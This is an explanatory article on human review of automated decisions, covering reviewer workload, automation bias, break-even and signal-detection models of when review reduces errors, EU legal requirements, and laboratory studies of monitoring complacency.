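# Human review of AI decisions under high workload and automation bias

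## Human review of automated decisions and what can go wrong with it

In human review of AI decisions, a person checks what an automated system decides and has the power to change the result. Welfare offices, courts, hospitals, lenders and employers use it, and many laws require it. The natural comparison is with full automation, in which the system's decisions take effect without a person checking them. Whether review improves on full automation depends a good deal on the reviewer's working conditions.

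A claims examiner at an insurance company might review a system's recommendations to pay or refuse claims, confirming or changing each one. If she reviews 50 claims in an eight-hour day, she has 9.6 minutes for each. If the company then extends the system to more of its business and sends her 500 claims a day, she has 58 seconds for each, assuming she takes no breaks. Her job title and her authority to overrule the system stay the same. If the system errs on 2% of claims, she now has ten wrong recommendations to catch each day instead of one. She used to have time to open the claimant's file and read the doctor's letter, but now she can read little besides the system's summary.

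Workload is the demand on a reviewer's attention. It depends on the number of cases, the time available for each, and any other tasks the reviewer must do at once. An examiner who must also answer the telephone has a higher workload than a colleague with the same number of claims. In the example, a high workload has two effects that are easy to confuse. The examiner pays less attention to each claim, and she does not have time for the evidence that takes longest to read.

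### Three ways to arrange the check

The examiner works under the strictest arrangement, in which no decision takes effect until a person approves it. When volume rises, she has less time for each case unless the employer hires more reviewers or lets a queue build up.

In a second arrangement, the system acts and a person watches, stepping in when something looks wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into monitoring, which means observing the system's behaviour against a benchmark, and intervening, which can mean correcting an output, halting a process or passing a case to someone senior. If the person's attention lapses, the system's decision stands. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver watched a television show on her phone. The European Data Protection Supervisor recounts the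 crash in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on the assumptions people make about oversight. American crash investigators found the driver's distraction at fault, and also found that Uber's design did too little to keep her watching.

Selective review sends only some decisions to a person, usually those judged riskiest or least certain. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the example of a hiring tool that filters out applicants whom the system has clearly assessed fairly, leaving the reviewer far fewer cases. They also describe a more formal version, conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. A single answer is accepted automatically, and a person chooses only when the set contains several. On certain tasks, limiting people's choices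 to the set made the joint decisions more accurate.

If the insurer sent the examiner only 50 of its 500 daily claims, she would again have 9.6 minutes for each, but any errors in the other 450 would go through unreviewed. Selective review therefore depends on how the cases are chosen. A rule based on the system's own confidence will miss errors that the system makes with high confidence. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will refer its difficult cases to a person, because many systems cannot reliably detect when a case is beyond their abilities, and even one that registers high uncertainty may proceed unless its designers have built in a mechanism for deferring to a person.

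### Automation bias and the evidence a reviewer uses

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over contrary evidence. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) notes that experts are susceptible to it too, and distinguishes two kinds of error it produces. A commission error means following a wrong recommendation. For example, an examiner refuses a claim because the system says the policy has lapsed, even though the file contains a receipt for the premium. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, an examiner who has come to rely on the system to mark suspicious invoices pays a forged one that it did not mark.

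Complacency, a related failing, means checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. An examiner who opens one file in twenty is complacent if the system errs on one claim in ten, but she may be using her time well if it errs on one in ten thousand. Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias is especially likely with a reliable system, because it is then rational to attend to something else. They add that a long run without bad consequences can turn this choice into what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Experiments on monitoring under high workload have tested this pattern directly.

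Some reviewers also overrule correct recommendations because they trust the system too little or themselves too much. An organisation that worries only about rubber-stamping will miss these errors, and a campaign to make reviewers more sceptical can cause more of them.

A reviewer needs cues, which are pieces of information that help her judge whether a decision is right, including the system's own output. A cue's diagnosticity is how well it separates wrong decisions from right ones, measured as how many times more often it appears with the wrong ones. If the admission date on the hospital's letter conflicts with the date on the claim form in 30% of wrongly decided claims and 3% of rightly decided ones, the conflict has a diagnosticity of 10. If 30% of wrongly decided claims and 25% of rightly decided ones are for large sums, the size of the claim has a diagnosticity of 1.2, and an examiner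 who relies on it is close to guessing.

Even when she sees the good cue, she has to look further, which takes time. Among 500 claims with ten errors, the conflicting dates appear in about three of the wrong decisions and about fifteen of the right ones, so she cannot overrule the system each time she sees them. She also finds the conflict only if she opens the hospital's letter.

### Why the comparison needs three arms

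A fair test of human review compares the person alone, the system alone and the two together on similar cases, with an independent way to determine the right answer. Many evaluations don't test the system alone, so they can't show whether adding a reviewer improves on the system's decisions.

Say that the examiner working alone decides 150 of every 1,000 claims wrongly, and that the system alone gets 50 wrong. When she reviews its recommendations, the final decisions contain 80 errors. A study that compared only the first figure with the last would report that errors had fallen by almost half, and its readers might well credit the partnership. In fact the insurer would have done better to leave her out. She corrected 20 of the system's 50 mistakes, a catch rate of 40%. But she also changed 50 of its 950 right decisions to wrong ones, a false override rate of about 5%, and because right decisions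 were so much more common, that small rate cost more than the large one saved. (The exact point at which the two balance is the break-even condition, which mathematical models of review derive.)

| Per 1,000 claims (invented figures) | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Examiner alone | 150 |
| System alone | 50 |
| Examiner reviewing the system | 80 |

Leaving the person alone out of the comparison can hide a different problem. If she is better than the system, review would probably beat full automation, but she might do better still without the system's advice. Gaube and colleagues rank three things oversight might achieve, from easiest to hardest: handover, where the person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits; error detection, where she spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them; and synergy, where person and system together outperform either alone. Only the three-arm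 comparison can establish synergy. Once a system is in place, showing that review improves on the system alone is enough to justify keeping it. The EDPS sets the same standard, defining "meaningful" oversight as involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions.

Comparing people who have AI assistance with people deciding alone shows whether the assistance helps them. A court that will always leave sentencing to a judge wants to know this about a risk score. But the comparison doesn't show whether the judge adds anything to the score.

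### Why organisations and laws ask for review

People want a human in the process for at least four reasons. A reviewer may correct errors by noticing that the system has misread a document or met a case unlike any in its training data. A reviewer might also catch unfairness, such as a pattern of worse treatment for one group or a rule that is unjust to someone in unusual circumstances. Review is supposed to secure accountability by giving the affected person someone who must answer for the result. It also lends legitimacy to decisions. Green cites research in which people considered algorithms' decisions less trustworthy and less fair than those made by humans, and found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm.

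The evidence here is mainly about error correction and fairness, because researchers can check both against outcomes. Someone may reasonably believe that a refused asylum seeker is owed a human decision even if the human is no more accurate than the automated system, and counting errors can't show whether that belief is right.

In the European Union, the demand for human review has two main legal sources. One is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Because of the word "solely", an employer could try to avoid the rule by adding a person who does nothing. Guidance from the EU's privacy regulators in 2018 tried to close that gap by requiring oversight that is more than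 "a token gesture". The GDPR is now under revision, and the digital-rights network EDRi (2026) warned that the proposed changes could make automated decisions the default in employment, credit and access to services and reduce human intervention to a formality. This is a campaign group's forecast about a text still under negotiation. Member states have agreed their position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, and talks with the European Parliament will start once Parliament has agreed its own.

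Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further and addresses the quality of the check. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding a system's limits, interpreting and overriding its output, and stopping it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The article names automation bias and requires providers to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of it. For some biometric identification systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in policing, migration, border control or asylum where this requirement is disproportionate under the law. These duties do not yet apply. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August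 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. The legal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The company that built the claims examiner's system can put a warning on the screen, but her employer decides that she will see 500 claims a day, and Article 14 sets no minimum time per case.

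### Green's objection and the conditions for effective oversight

Green doubts that rules of this kind can work. He surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents on government algorithms from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that all of them assume people can judge the quality of algorithmic outputs. On his reading, the vast majority of research shows that people do this badly, accepting wrong recommendations and rejecting right ones. A right to ask for human review after the event helps little, because it puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, who may not know the right exists.

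Green's second criticism is that if review does not work, requiring it does harm, because the requirement makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and lets vendors and agencies shift the blame for its mistakes onto junior staff. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should justify its use in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and obtain public approval. He acknowledges some contrary evidence, notably a study of child-welfare screening in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

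Sterz and colleagues answer that nobody can say whether oversight works without first saying what would make it effective. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and hold that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can actually change the system's decision or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and what would avert it.
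- **Self-control:** she can choose a course of action and carry it through, which a person who is exhausted or numbed by boredom may not manage.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, and has no stronger reason to do something else.

By this standard, the examiner with 58 seconds has causal power, since the override works, but probably lacks epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as a threat to both conditions, and exhaustion and automation bias as threats to every condition except causal power. Some safeguards can both help and harm review. A reviewer who must account for her decisions may take more care. But if she has to file a report each time she overrules the system, and expects to have trouble explaining herself, she may let stand a decision she knows is wrong.

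Sterz and colleagues can accept all of Green's evidence, which comes from people working with whatever time, training and information they had, and reply that the necessary conditions were missing. But those conditions include "sufficient" knowledge and power, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is sufficient. A reviewer's failure can therefore always be blamed afterwards on too little knowledge. The list of conditions is useful for finding out why a review process fails, but it cannot show that a given process succeeds. That still requires the evidence Green asks agencies to produce.

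The EDPS adopts the four conditions with slight changes and makes organisations as well as individual reviewers responsible for meeting them. Its cases show how an employer can prevent staff from using the authority that the rules give them. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Its advisers had formal authority to change the result, but they had excessive workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to issue debt notices, performance targets rewarded staff for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review.

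The EDPS recommends no fixed minimum review time because some judgements take longer than others. A reviewer can confirm in a moment that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to decide whether it shows an offence. Similarly, the claims examiner can check in 58 seconds that a form is signed, but not whether a back injury justifies six months off work.

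## Mathematical models of when a reviewer reduces errors

Sterz and colleagues left open how much a reviewer must know to oversee a system effectively. For yes-or-no decisions, simple arithmetic gives a minimum, which depends on how often the system is wrong.

### The break-even condition

Let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, h the reviewer's catch rate and f her false override rate. Under full automation the error rate is e. Review removes a share h of those errors, because changing a wrong yes-or-no decision always makes it right. It also adds errors, because the reviewer turns a share f of the right decisions into wrong ones. The error rate after review is

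e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

which is lower than e only if

h/f > (1 − e)/e

The left side is how many times more likely the reviewer is to overrule a wrong decision than a right one. The right side is the number of right decisions the system makes for each wrong one.

Suppose the insurer's system errs on 5% of claims, and the examiner catches 60% of the errors but overrides 3% of the correct decisions. In 1,000 claims, the system makes 50 errors. She corrects 30 of them but wrongly overrides an average of 28.5 correct decisions, so the total falls only to 48.5. The ratio of her catch rate to her false override rate is 20, and it must exceed 19 for her to reduce errors. If a heavier workload cuts her catch rate to 40% and her false override rate stays at 3%, she corrects only 20 errors and the total rises to 58.5, so the insurer would do better with no reviewer.

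If the insurer restores her review time and buys a better system, one that errs on 1% of claims, she corrects six of the ten errors but spoils 29.7 right decisions, so errors rise from 10 to 33.7. She reviews as well as before, but the ratio she needs has risen from 19 to 99. At this error rate, each percentage point of false overrides adds 9.9 errors, about as many as the system makes, so even a reviewer who caught every error would do harm if she overrode more than about 1% of the right decisions. A reviewer of a more accurate system must therefore be better at telling wrong decisions from right ones, and an employer who upgrades the system without changing the review process can make a useful review harmful.

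The two kinds of mistake often differ in cost. If a wrong decision that she lets stand costs M, and a right decision that she spoils costs S, the condition becomes

h/f > (1 − e)/e × S/M

The harm done by a missed error or a false override depends on what the system recommended. Suppose a wrongful refusal does five times the harm of a wrongful payment, and the system recommends both refusals and payments, with an error rate of 5% for each. When it recommends refusal, a missed error leaves a wrongful refusal in place and a false override produces a wrongful payment, so the required ratio drops from 19 to 3.8. When it recommends payment, the harms are reversed and the required ratio rises to 95. An examiner with a ratio of 20 should therefore review only the refusals.

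### What a warning sign is worth

The same arithmetic applies to a single cue. Suppose a warning sign, such as a missing signature page, appears in 40% of the system's wrong outputs and 2% of its right ones, so its diagnosticity is 20. If the error rate is 5%, the odds that a decision is right are 19 to 1 before the examiner looks at it. In 1,000 claims, the sign appears in 20 wrong decisions and 19 right ones. A decision with the sign is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, so overriding it is narrowly justified.

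At an error rate of 1%, the odds that a decision is correct are 99 to 1. In 1,000 decisions, the sign now appears in 4 of the 10 wrong ones and about 20 of the 990 right ones. An examiner who overrode every decision with the sign would fix 4 errors and add about 20, raising the total from 10 to about 26. She should treat the sign as a reason to look further.

If she finds a second sign, she can multiply the two ratios, provided the signs are independent among right decisions and among wrong ones. A second sign with a diagnosticity of 5 would bring the combined ratio to 100, just enough to override at the 1% error rate. Two signs with a common cause provide less evidence than the product of their ratios implies. For example, if a missing page also leaves a blank field in the summary, she learns little more from the blank field.

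### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer can fail because she cannot tell the AI's wrong decisions from its right ones, or because she overrides it on too little evidence. Signal detection theory, a framework for analysing how people and sensors distinguish a signal from noise, separates these two causes.

In signal detection theory, each claim gives the examiner some amount of evidence that the system decided wrongly, measured on a single scale. Wrong decisions produce more of this evidence on average than correct ones, but the two distributions overlap. In the standard version of the theory, both are bell curves with the same spread. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero, the examiner is guessing. Her criterion is the amount of evidence she needs before she overrides the system. If she lowers it, she catches more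 wrong decisions but also overrides more correct ones, and her sensitivity stays the same.

The examiner who catches 60% of errors and overrides 3% of right decisions has a d′ of about 2.1. When workload cuts her catch rate to 40%, her d′ falls to about 1.6. If missed errors and wrong overrides are equally harmful, she should ideally override a decision only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely to occur with a wrong decision as with a right one, for a system that is right 95% of the time, or 99 times as likely for a system that is right 99% of the time. The table shows the expected results if she adopted this criterion.

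| Errors per 1,000 claims (invented figures) | System errs on 5% | System errs on 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 50 | 10 |
| Examiner with enough time (d′ 2.1), actual criterion | 48.5 | 33.7 |
| The same examiner, ideal criterion | 38 | 9.2 |
| Overloaded examiner (d′ 1.6), actual criterion | 58.5 | 35.7 |
| The same examiner, ideal criterion | 46 | 9.9 |

With an ideal criterion, even the overloaded examiner no longer increases the expected error rate, and the same is true of a reviewer with any sensitivity. She could leave the error rate at e by never overriding the system, and the ideal criterion is by definition the one that gives the fewest expected errors, so its expected error rate cannot exceed e. She may still add errors in a particular batch of claims, and she needs to know roughly how often the system is wrong to set the criterion.

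Harm therefore comes from overriding too readily. A reviewer with little information of her own is almost useless even with the best criterion. At a d′ of 1 and an error rate of 5%, the ideal reviewer catches fewer than 1% of the errors and reduces the total by about one error per 10,000 decisions. If the same reviewer acted as though right and wrong decisions were equally common, the final decisions would contain about 308 errors per 1,000, compared with 50 without review.

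The relevant d′ measures the reviewer's ability to spot the system's mistakes, which can differ from her ability to decide claims. An experienced examiner may decide most claims correctly but catch few of the system's errors if she reads the same summary and is misled by the same entries. To catch more, she needs information the system lacks or a better way of interpreting the information they share.

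Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply this framework to oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. They argue that oversight is effective only if people reliably detect errors, which include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either how well people detect errors or how readily they report them. Unfairness complicates the analysis because the standard of fairness determines whether a reviewer caught an unfair output or raised a false alarm. An examiner who objects that the system refuses more claims from one district is right under a standard of equal refusal rates, but may be wrong under a standard that compares only claims with similar evidence. The insurer therefore has to choose a standard before it can measure how often she catches unfair outputs.

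Accuracy alone does not show which failing a reviewer has. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares systems that recommend an answer with systems that help an analyst weigh hypotheses. It finds that people using the second kind keep about the same evidence threshold as people without AI.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used a signal detection model to explain results from ten existing datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time, and its answer conflicted with the person's own in about a third of cases. In these conflicts, people kept their own answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong and 66% of the time when it was right, a ratio of 1.2. They needed a ratio of 1.6 to break even, because in every hundred cases there were about 21 conflicts in which the AI was right and 13 in which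 it was wrong. On these averages, people lost more right answers than they saved by keeping their own, although in some of the datasets people with advice were more accurate than the AI alone.

The remedy differed by task. In one dataset, people trying to recognise fake hotel reviews without advice were 51% accurate, barely better than chance, while the AI was 87% accurate. Berger and colleagues calculate that people who received its advice could have closed the gap just by accepting more of it, which is a change of criterion. In another dataset, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative with 88% accuracy, and the AI did so with 84%. Accepting more or less advice would have helped little. To match the alternative that Berger and colleagues favour, in which a second person settles disagreements between a human and an AI who judged separately, these people needed to become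 much better at telling good advice from bad.

### Selective review

Suppose the insurer can identify 100 of its 1,000 claims as risky, and these contain 30 of the 50 errors. The odds that the system is right about a risky claim are only 70 to 30, so the required ratio drops from 19 to 2.3. If the examiner with a 60% catch rate reviews only these claims, she corrects 18 errors and wrongly changes 2.1 right decisions, which reduces total errors from 50 to about 34. The overloaded examiner, with a 40% catch rate, still reduces the total to about 40.

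The other 900 claims contain 20 errors, so the required ratio there is 44. If the first examiner reviewed those claims as well, she would correct 12 errors but change 26.4 right decisions to wrong ones, a net increase of 14.4 errors. Reviewing everything therefore reduces her total by only 1.5 errors, because this increase offsets most of the 15.9-error reduction on the risky claims.

The flag marks 60% of the wrong decisions and about 7% of the right ones, so it is a cue with a diagnosticity of about 8. This divides the diagnosticity the examiner needs by about 8, from 19 to roughly 2.3, but she has to supply the remainder from other evidence. If the system flags claims with illegible documents and she overrides because the documents are illegible, the insurer is counting one cue twice. The calculation also assumes that her rates stay the same on flagged claims, and they may not. Fewer claims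 give her more time for each, but the flagged ones may be harder, and she may override more readily when she knows a claim has been flagged. Reviewing only the flagged claims also leaves the 20 errors outside that group uncorrected.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a way to limit the share of errors that escape review. An organisation sets the limit, and an algorithm tries to send as few decisions as possible to an auditor while staying under it. The algorithm uses a rough signal of reliability, such as the AI's stated confidence or a score from a second AI. Over a long run of decisions, it is guaranteed to stay within the limit whatever the pattern of errors, even if an adversary adjusts them in response to earlier audits. In the insurer's example, 40% of errors escape review, so a 10% limit would require the insurer to review many more claims. But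 the limit doesn't count errors that the auditor reviews and misses. If 10% of errors escape review and the auditor catches 60% of the rest, 46% of all errors remain uncorrected.

A fixed limit of this kind does not account for how extra cases affect the reviewer. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) include this effect in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*. Their system takes a batch of cases, decides some itself and refers the rest to a person, whose accuracy depends on how many she receives. For each case, it computes how much a referral would reduce the expected loss from error.

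In their experiment, the task was to label objects on a radar screen as hostile or not. The penalty was 12 points for missing a hostile object and 8 for a false alarm. If the system assigns an object a 40% chance of being hostile, its best guess has an expected penalty of 4.8 points. A person who follows her instructions perfectly catches 87% of hostile objects and mislabels 4.6% of the others, so her expected penalty is about 0.8, and referring the case to her saves about four points. If the system puts the chance at 2%, its expected penalty is 0.24 and hers is 0.39, so the system should keep that case even though she is more accurate overall.

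The algorithm repeats this calculation for every workload it might give the reviewer, using the accuracy that people achieve at that workload. For each workload, it selects the cases with the largest savings and adds up those savings, then it picks the workload with the largest total. Referring a tenth case may be a mistake even if reviewing it would bring a saving, because the extra case makes the reviewer less accurate on the other nine.

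To measure how accuracy changes with workload, Kaza and colleagues had people classify 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects in two minutes. They then gave 14 other people some rounds with objects selected by the algorithm and some with objects selected at random. Costs were clearly lower when the algorithm selected the objects. Both policies used a person, so the trial does not show how either compares with full automation.

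The measured effect of workload also calls for some caution. Kaza and colleagues discarded the data of 10 of the 28 people in the first experiment because they had finished less than 55% of their tasks, and these may well have been the people whom workload affected most. The computer labelled any unfinished object more or less at random, so some of the decline at high workloads reflects these random labels. Participants judged each object afresh, and the model assumes that they never see the system's assessment, so it does not account for automation bias.

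Both approaches need some estimate of where the system is unreliable. An organisation that lacks one can develop it while checking the system's output. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) presents an algorithm that divides a fixed budget of human checks among many tasks, using the results of earlier checks to allocate later ones.

### Different cutoffs for alarms and silence

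So far the reviewer has applied one criterion to everything. But many automated systems work as alarms, and a person can sensibly respond differently to an alarm than to silence. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed such systems in automated factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms, where one part of the system watches a process and alerts a human monitor. In the same year Robinson and Sorkin proposed the contingent criterion model, in which the person uses a low criterion after an alarm and a high one when the system is silent.

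Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, used a task that shows how the cutoffs work. Participants played quality inspectors in a factory where 40% of items were defective. Defective items tended to be longer, but their lengths overlapped with those of good items. A correct answer earned one point, rejecting a good item lost one and accepting a defective item lost two. The lower frequency of defects and the extra penalty for missing one cancel out, so an inspector working alone should reject an item whenever its length is more typical of a defective item than of a good one.

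In the next case, the inspector also sees a light that turns red for 87% of defective items and 13% of good ones. A red light multiplies the odds of a defect by about seven, and a green light divides them by about seven. The inspector should reject the item after red and accept it after green, unless its length favours the opposite decision by more than seven to one.

The two cutoffs correspond to two habits that automation researchers measure separately. Compliance is acting when the system raises an alarm, and reliance is not acting when it doesn't. An inspector who uses the same cutoff after red and green is ignoring the light. If her cutoffs are too far apart, she defers to the light too much, and makes commission errors when it is wrongly red and omission errors when it is wrongly green. But she will make some of both even with perfect cutoffs, because the light is usually right and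 her own evidence is sometimes weak. To prove automation bias, a researcher therefore has to show that she followed the system more often than the evidence justified, not just that she made a commission error.

In practice, people tend to move their cutoffs in the right direction but not far enough. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) found that a mixture of two strategies best described its participants, who adjusted their cutoffs on some trials and deferred to the aid on others.

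### How much the reviewer contributes

If the light is much better than the inspector, her best cutoffs are so far apart that she nearly always does what it indicates. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) turn this observation into a measure of a person's unique contribution. They use entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Let X be the person's action and Y the system's classification. Her share of responsibility is

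H(X|Y) / H(X)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about what she will do, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the system's output. If its output always settles what she does, her share is zero. If her choices have no connection with its output, her share is 100%.

Suppose the insurer's system recommends refusing half of all claims, and the examiner reverses 3% of its refusals and 3% of its payments. Before the recommendation is known, her decision has one bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. Afterwards, about 0.19 bits remain, so her share is 19%.

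Douer and Meyer applied the measure to autonomous weapons, assuming that the operator is perfectly rational and knows exactly how good the system is. The operator's share fell below 20% when the system was more than twice as sensitive as she was, and was close to zero when it was more than three times as sensitive. When both were highly sensitive, her share was about half. They conclude that a human contributes substantially only when she brings something the automation lacks, such as a separate source of information.

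They also found that the share can be the same whether the operator must approve each attack or can only stop it, because she has the same information and the same choice in both cases. By this measure, requiring prior approval does not guarantee more meaningful control. But the result assumes an ideal operator. When a real operator's attention lapses, an attack that needs her approval will be delayed, while one she can only stop will go ahead.

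A small share can still matter a great deal if it consists of a few well-chosen vetoes. A large share is not always good, since a reviewer who ignored the system and decided every claim by coin toss would score 100%.

In Douer and Meyer's laboratory test, people contributed too much. Sixty students inspected items with the help of a light, and the researchers controlled how informative the item's length was and how accurate the light was. They compared each group's actual share of responsibility with an ideal inspector's share, and measured the combined sensitivity of person and light.

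| Person's d′ | Light's d′ | Ideal share | Actual share | Ideal joint d′ | Actual joint d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

People with poor information and an accurate light should have contributed 12% but contributed 46%. Person and light together reached a d′ of 2.0, below the 2.3 of the light alone, so these people would have done better to follow the light every time. They had noticed that this light was the better of the two they tried, but Douer and Meyer conclude that they still overestimated their own ability relative to the light's. When both person and light were accurate, the pair reached a d′ of 2.6, which was better than the light alone but still short of the ideal.

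Participants had a clear task, points after every trial and a light of constant quality, but they still used the light imperfectly. No group worked without the light, so the person's d′ in the table is what the rectangles' lengths made possible, not what participants achieved alone. The task also used rectangles on a screen, with a 40% defect rate. Errors are much rarer in most review work, so overriding too readily does more harm there.

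### What the models leave out

The break-even condition ignores the reviewer's time. At 9.6 minutes a claim, reviewing all 1,000 claims takes the examiner 160 hours and prevents 1.5 errors. Reviewing the 100 risky ones takes 16 hours and prevents about 16. Kaza and colleagues' model includes a penalty for each referral, but they set it to zero in the experiment. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates a break-even point from labour alone, for a reviewer who makes no false overrides. If a full check takes nine look-ups of three minutes each and an escaped error adds ten hours of work, checking every draft saves labour only when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The paper tested this on an AI reviewer, which mostly checked everything or nothing and switched near that point, but draws no conclusions from the test about how people behave.

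Delay is a separate harm, and it affects people whose claims the system decided correctly as well as those it wronged. If a review queue holds up 950 correct decisions for two weeks, the error count will not include that delay.

Many decisions also have more than two possible answers. When the question is how much to pay, an examiner may see that the system's figure is wrong and replace it with another wrong figure. If she notices 60% of the system's errors but finds the right answer for only 80% of those, she corrects 48% of the errors. At an error rate of 5%, this raises the total from 48.5 to 54.5 errors per 1,000 decisions. Counting errors this way is rather crude, since her figure may be wrong and still closer to the truth than the system's.

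Finally, the models assume that the reviewer's abilities are fixed or depend only on her current workload. Douer and Meyer kept their blocks to 50 trials to avoid fatigue, and Kaza and colleagues let people rest between rounds. An examiner who reviews 500 claims a day for a year may learn where the system goes wrong, or she may tire, grow careless or lose the skill of deciding claims herself. An insurer that measured her catch rate at 60% in her first month would expect 48.5 errors per 1,000 claims, but would be getting 58.5 if the rate had since fallen to 40%.

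## Laboratory studies of monitoring under high workload

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have measured how the share of automation failures a person catches changes with the other demands on their attention. In most of these studies, students use a simplified flight simulator in which an automatic system does part of the work and sometimes fails.

### Watching an automatic monitor while flying

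The most influential of these experiments come from Raja Parasuraman's laboratory at the Catholic University of America. In the two experiments reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), a total of 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while the computer monitored a set of gauges. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes more fully what appears to be the first experiment, which had 24 participants.

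Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block, each making the pointer on one of four gauges drift away from the centre. Usually the computer detected the fault, lit a red warning and corrected it within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on and the drifting pointer was the only sign. The participant then had ten seconds to press the right key before the fault cleared itself. For one group, the computer's reliability was constant, at 14 of the 16 faults detected in every block for half the participants and 9 for the other half. For a second group, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. All participants knew that the computer would miss some faults and that they were supposed to catch them.

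The two groups started about equal. After the fourth block, people with the variable computer were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people with the constant one kept missing most of them. In the 1993 paper, the gap was substantial after about 20 minutes. The experimenters switched the automation off without notice for the last 20 minutes of the final session. The constant group improved but never caught up with the variable group.

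Participants could see the faults. Both groups had high detection rates during practice, when they monitored the gauges by hand while doing the other two tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues also found detection "very efficient" when monitoring the automated gauges was the only task, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. Detection fell sharply only when participants had other tasks to do and the computer's reliability was constant.

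Even the inattentive group probably did better than full automation would have, because monitors had little chance to do harm in this task. The response keys did not work while the computer was correcting a fault, so nobody could undo a correct repair. The false override rate in the break-even condition was therefore close to zero, and any catch rate above zero was a gain. A claims examiner who can reverse correct decisions could do worse than full automation.

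### Carelessness or a sensible use of attention

Parasuraman and his colleagues first explained the result with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it and stop revising that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. People would therefore never settle on a view of a computer whose behavior changes every ten minutes.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people allocate attention. A person with several tasks shifts her attention away from whatever the automation seems to be handling. If nothing bad happens, learned carelessness sets in, and she is looking elsewhere when the automation next fails. They also allow for a second form of inattention, in which a person looks at information that contradicts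 the system but does not take it in. On this account, telling people to be careful should do little, because they still have the competing tasks.

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to inferring complacency from missed faults. Someone who divides her attention perfectly will still miss some events while she is looking at something else. To show that she is complacent, a researcher has to know how often she should look and show that she looks less often than that.

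In Parasuraman's task, a fault lasts ten seconds, so a participant must look at the gauges at least every ten seconds, or 60 times a block, to be sure of catching every one. With the more reliable computer, those 60 glances would catch the two faults it missed. Looking every 20 seconds would take half as many glances and catch one of the two on average. Whether the other 30 glances are worthwhile depends on how serious a missed fault is compared with a moment of bad steering, and the experiment did not specify this. The instructions even told participants to focus on steering and fuel, because the computer was handling the gauges.

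The objection applies more to the word "complacency" than to the finding. The group with the variable computer had the same instructions and, on average, the same number of faults to catch. It caught far more of them, with no significant loss on steering or fuel, so the constant group could apparently have watched the gauges more closely without doing much worse on the other tasks. A second sign of poor calibration is that detection rates did not differ significantly between people whose computer missed seven faults a block and people whose computer missed two, although the first group had much more reason to look. Parasuraman and colleagues found this result surprising.

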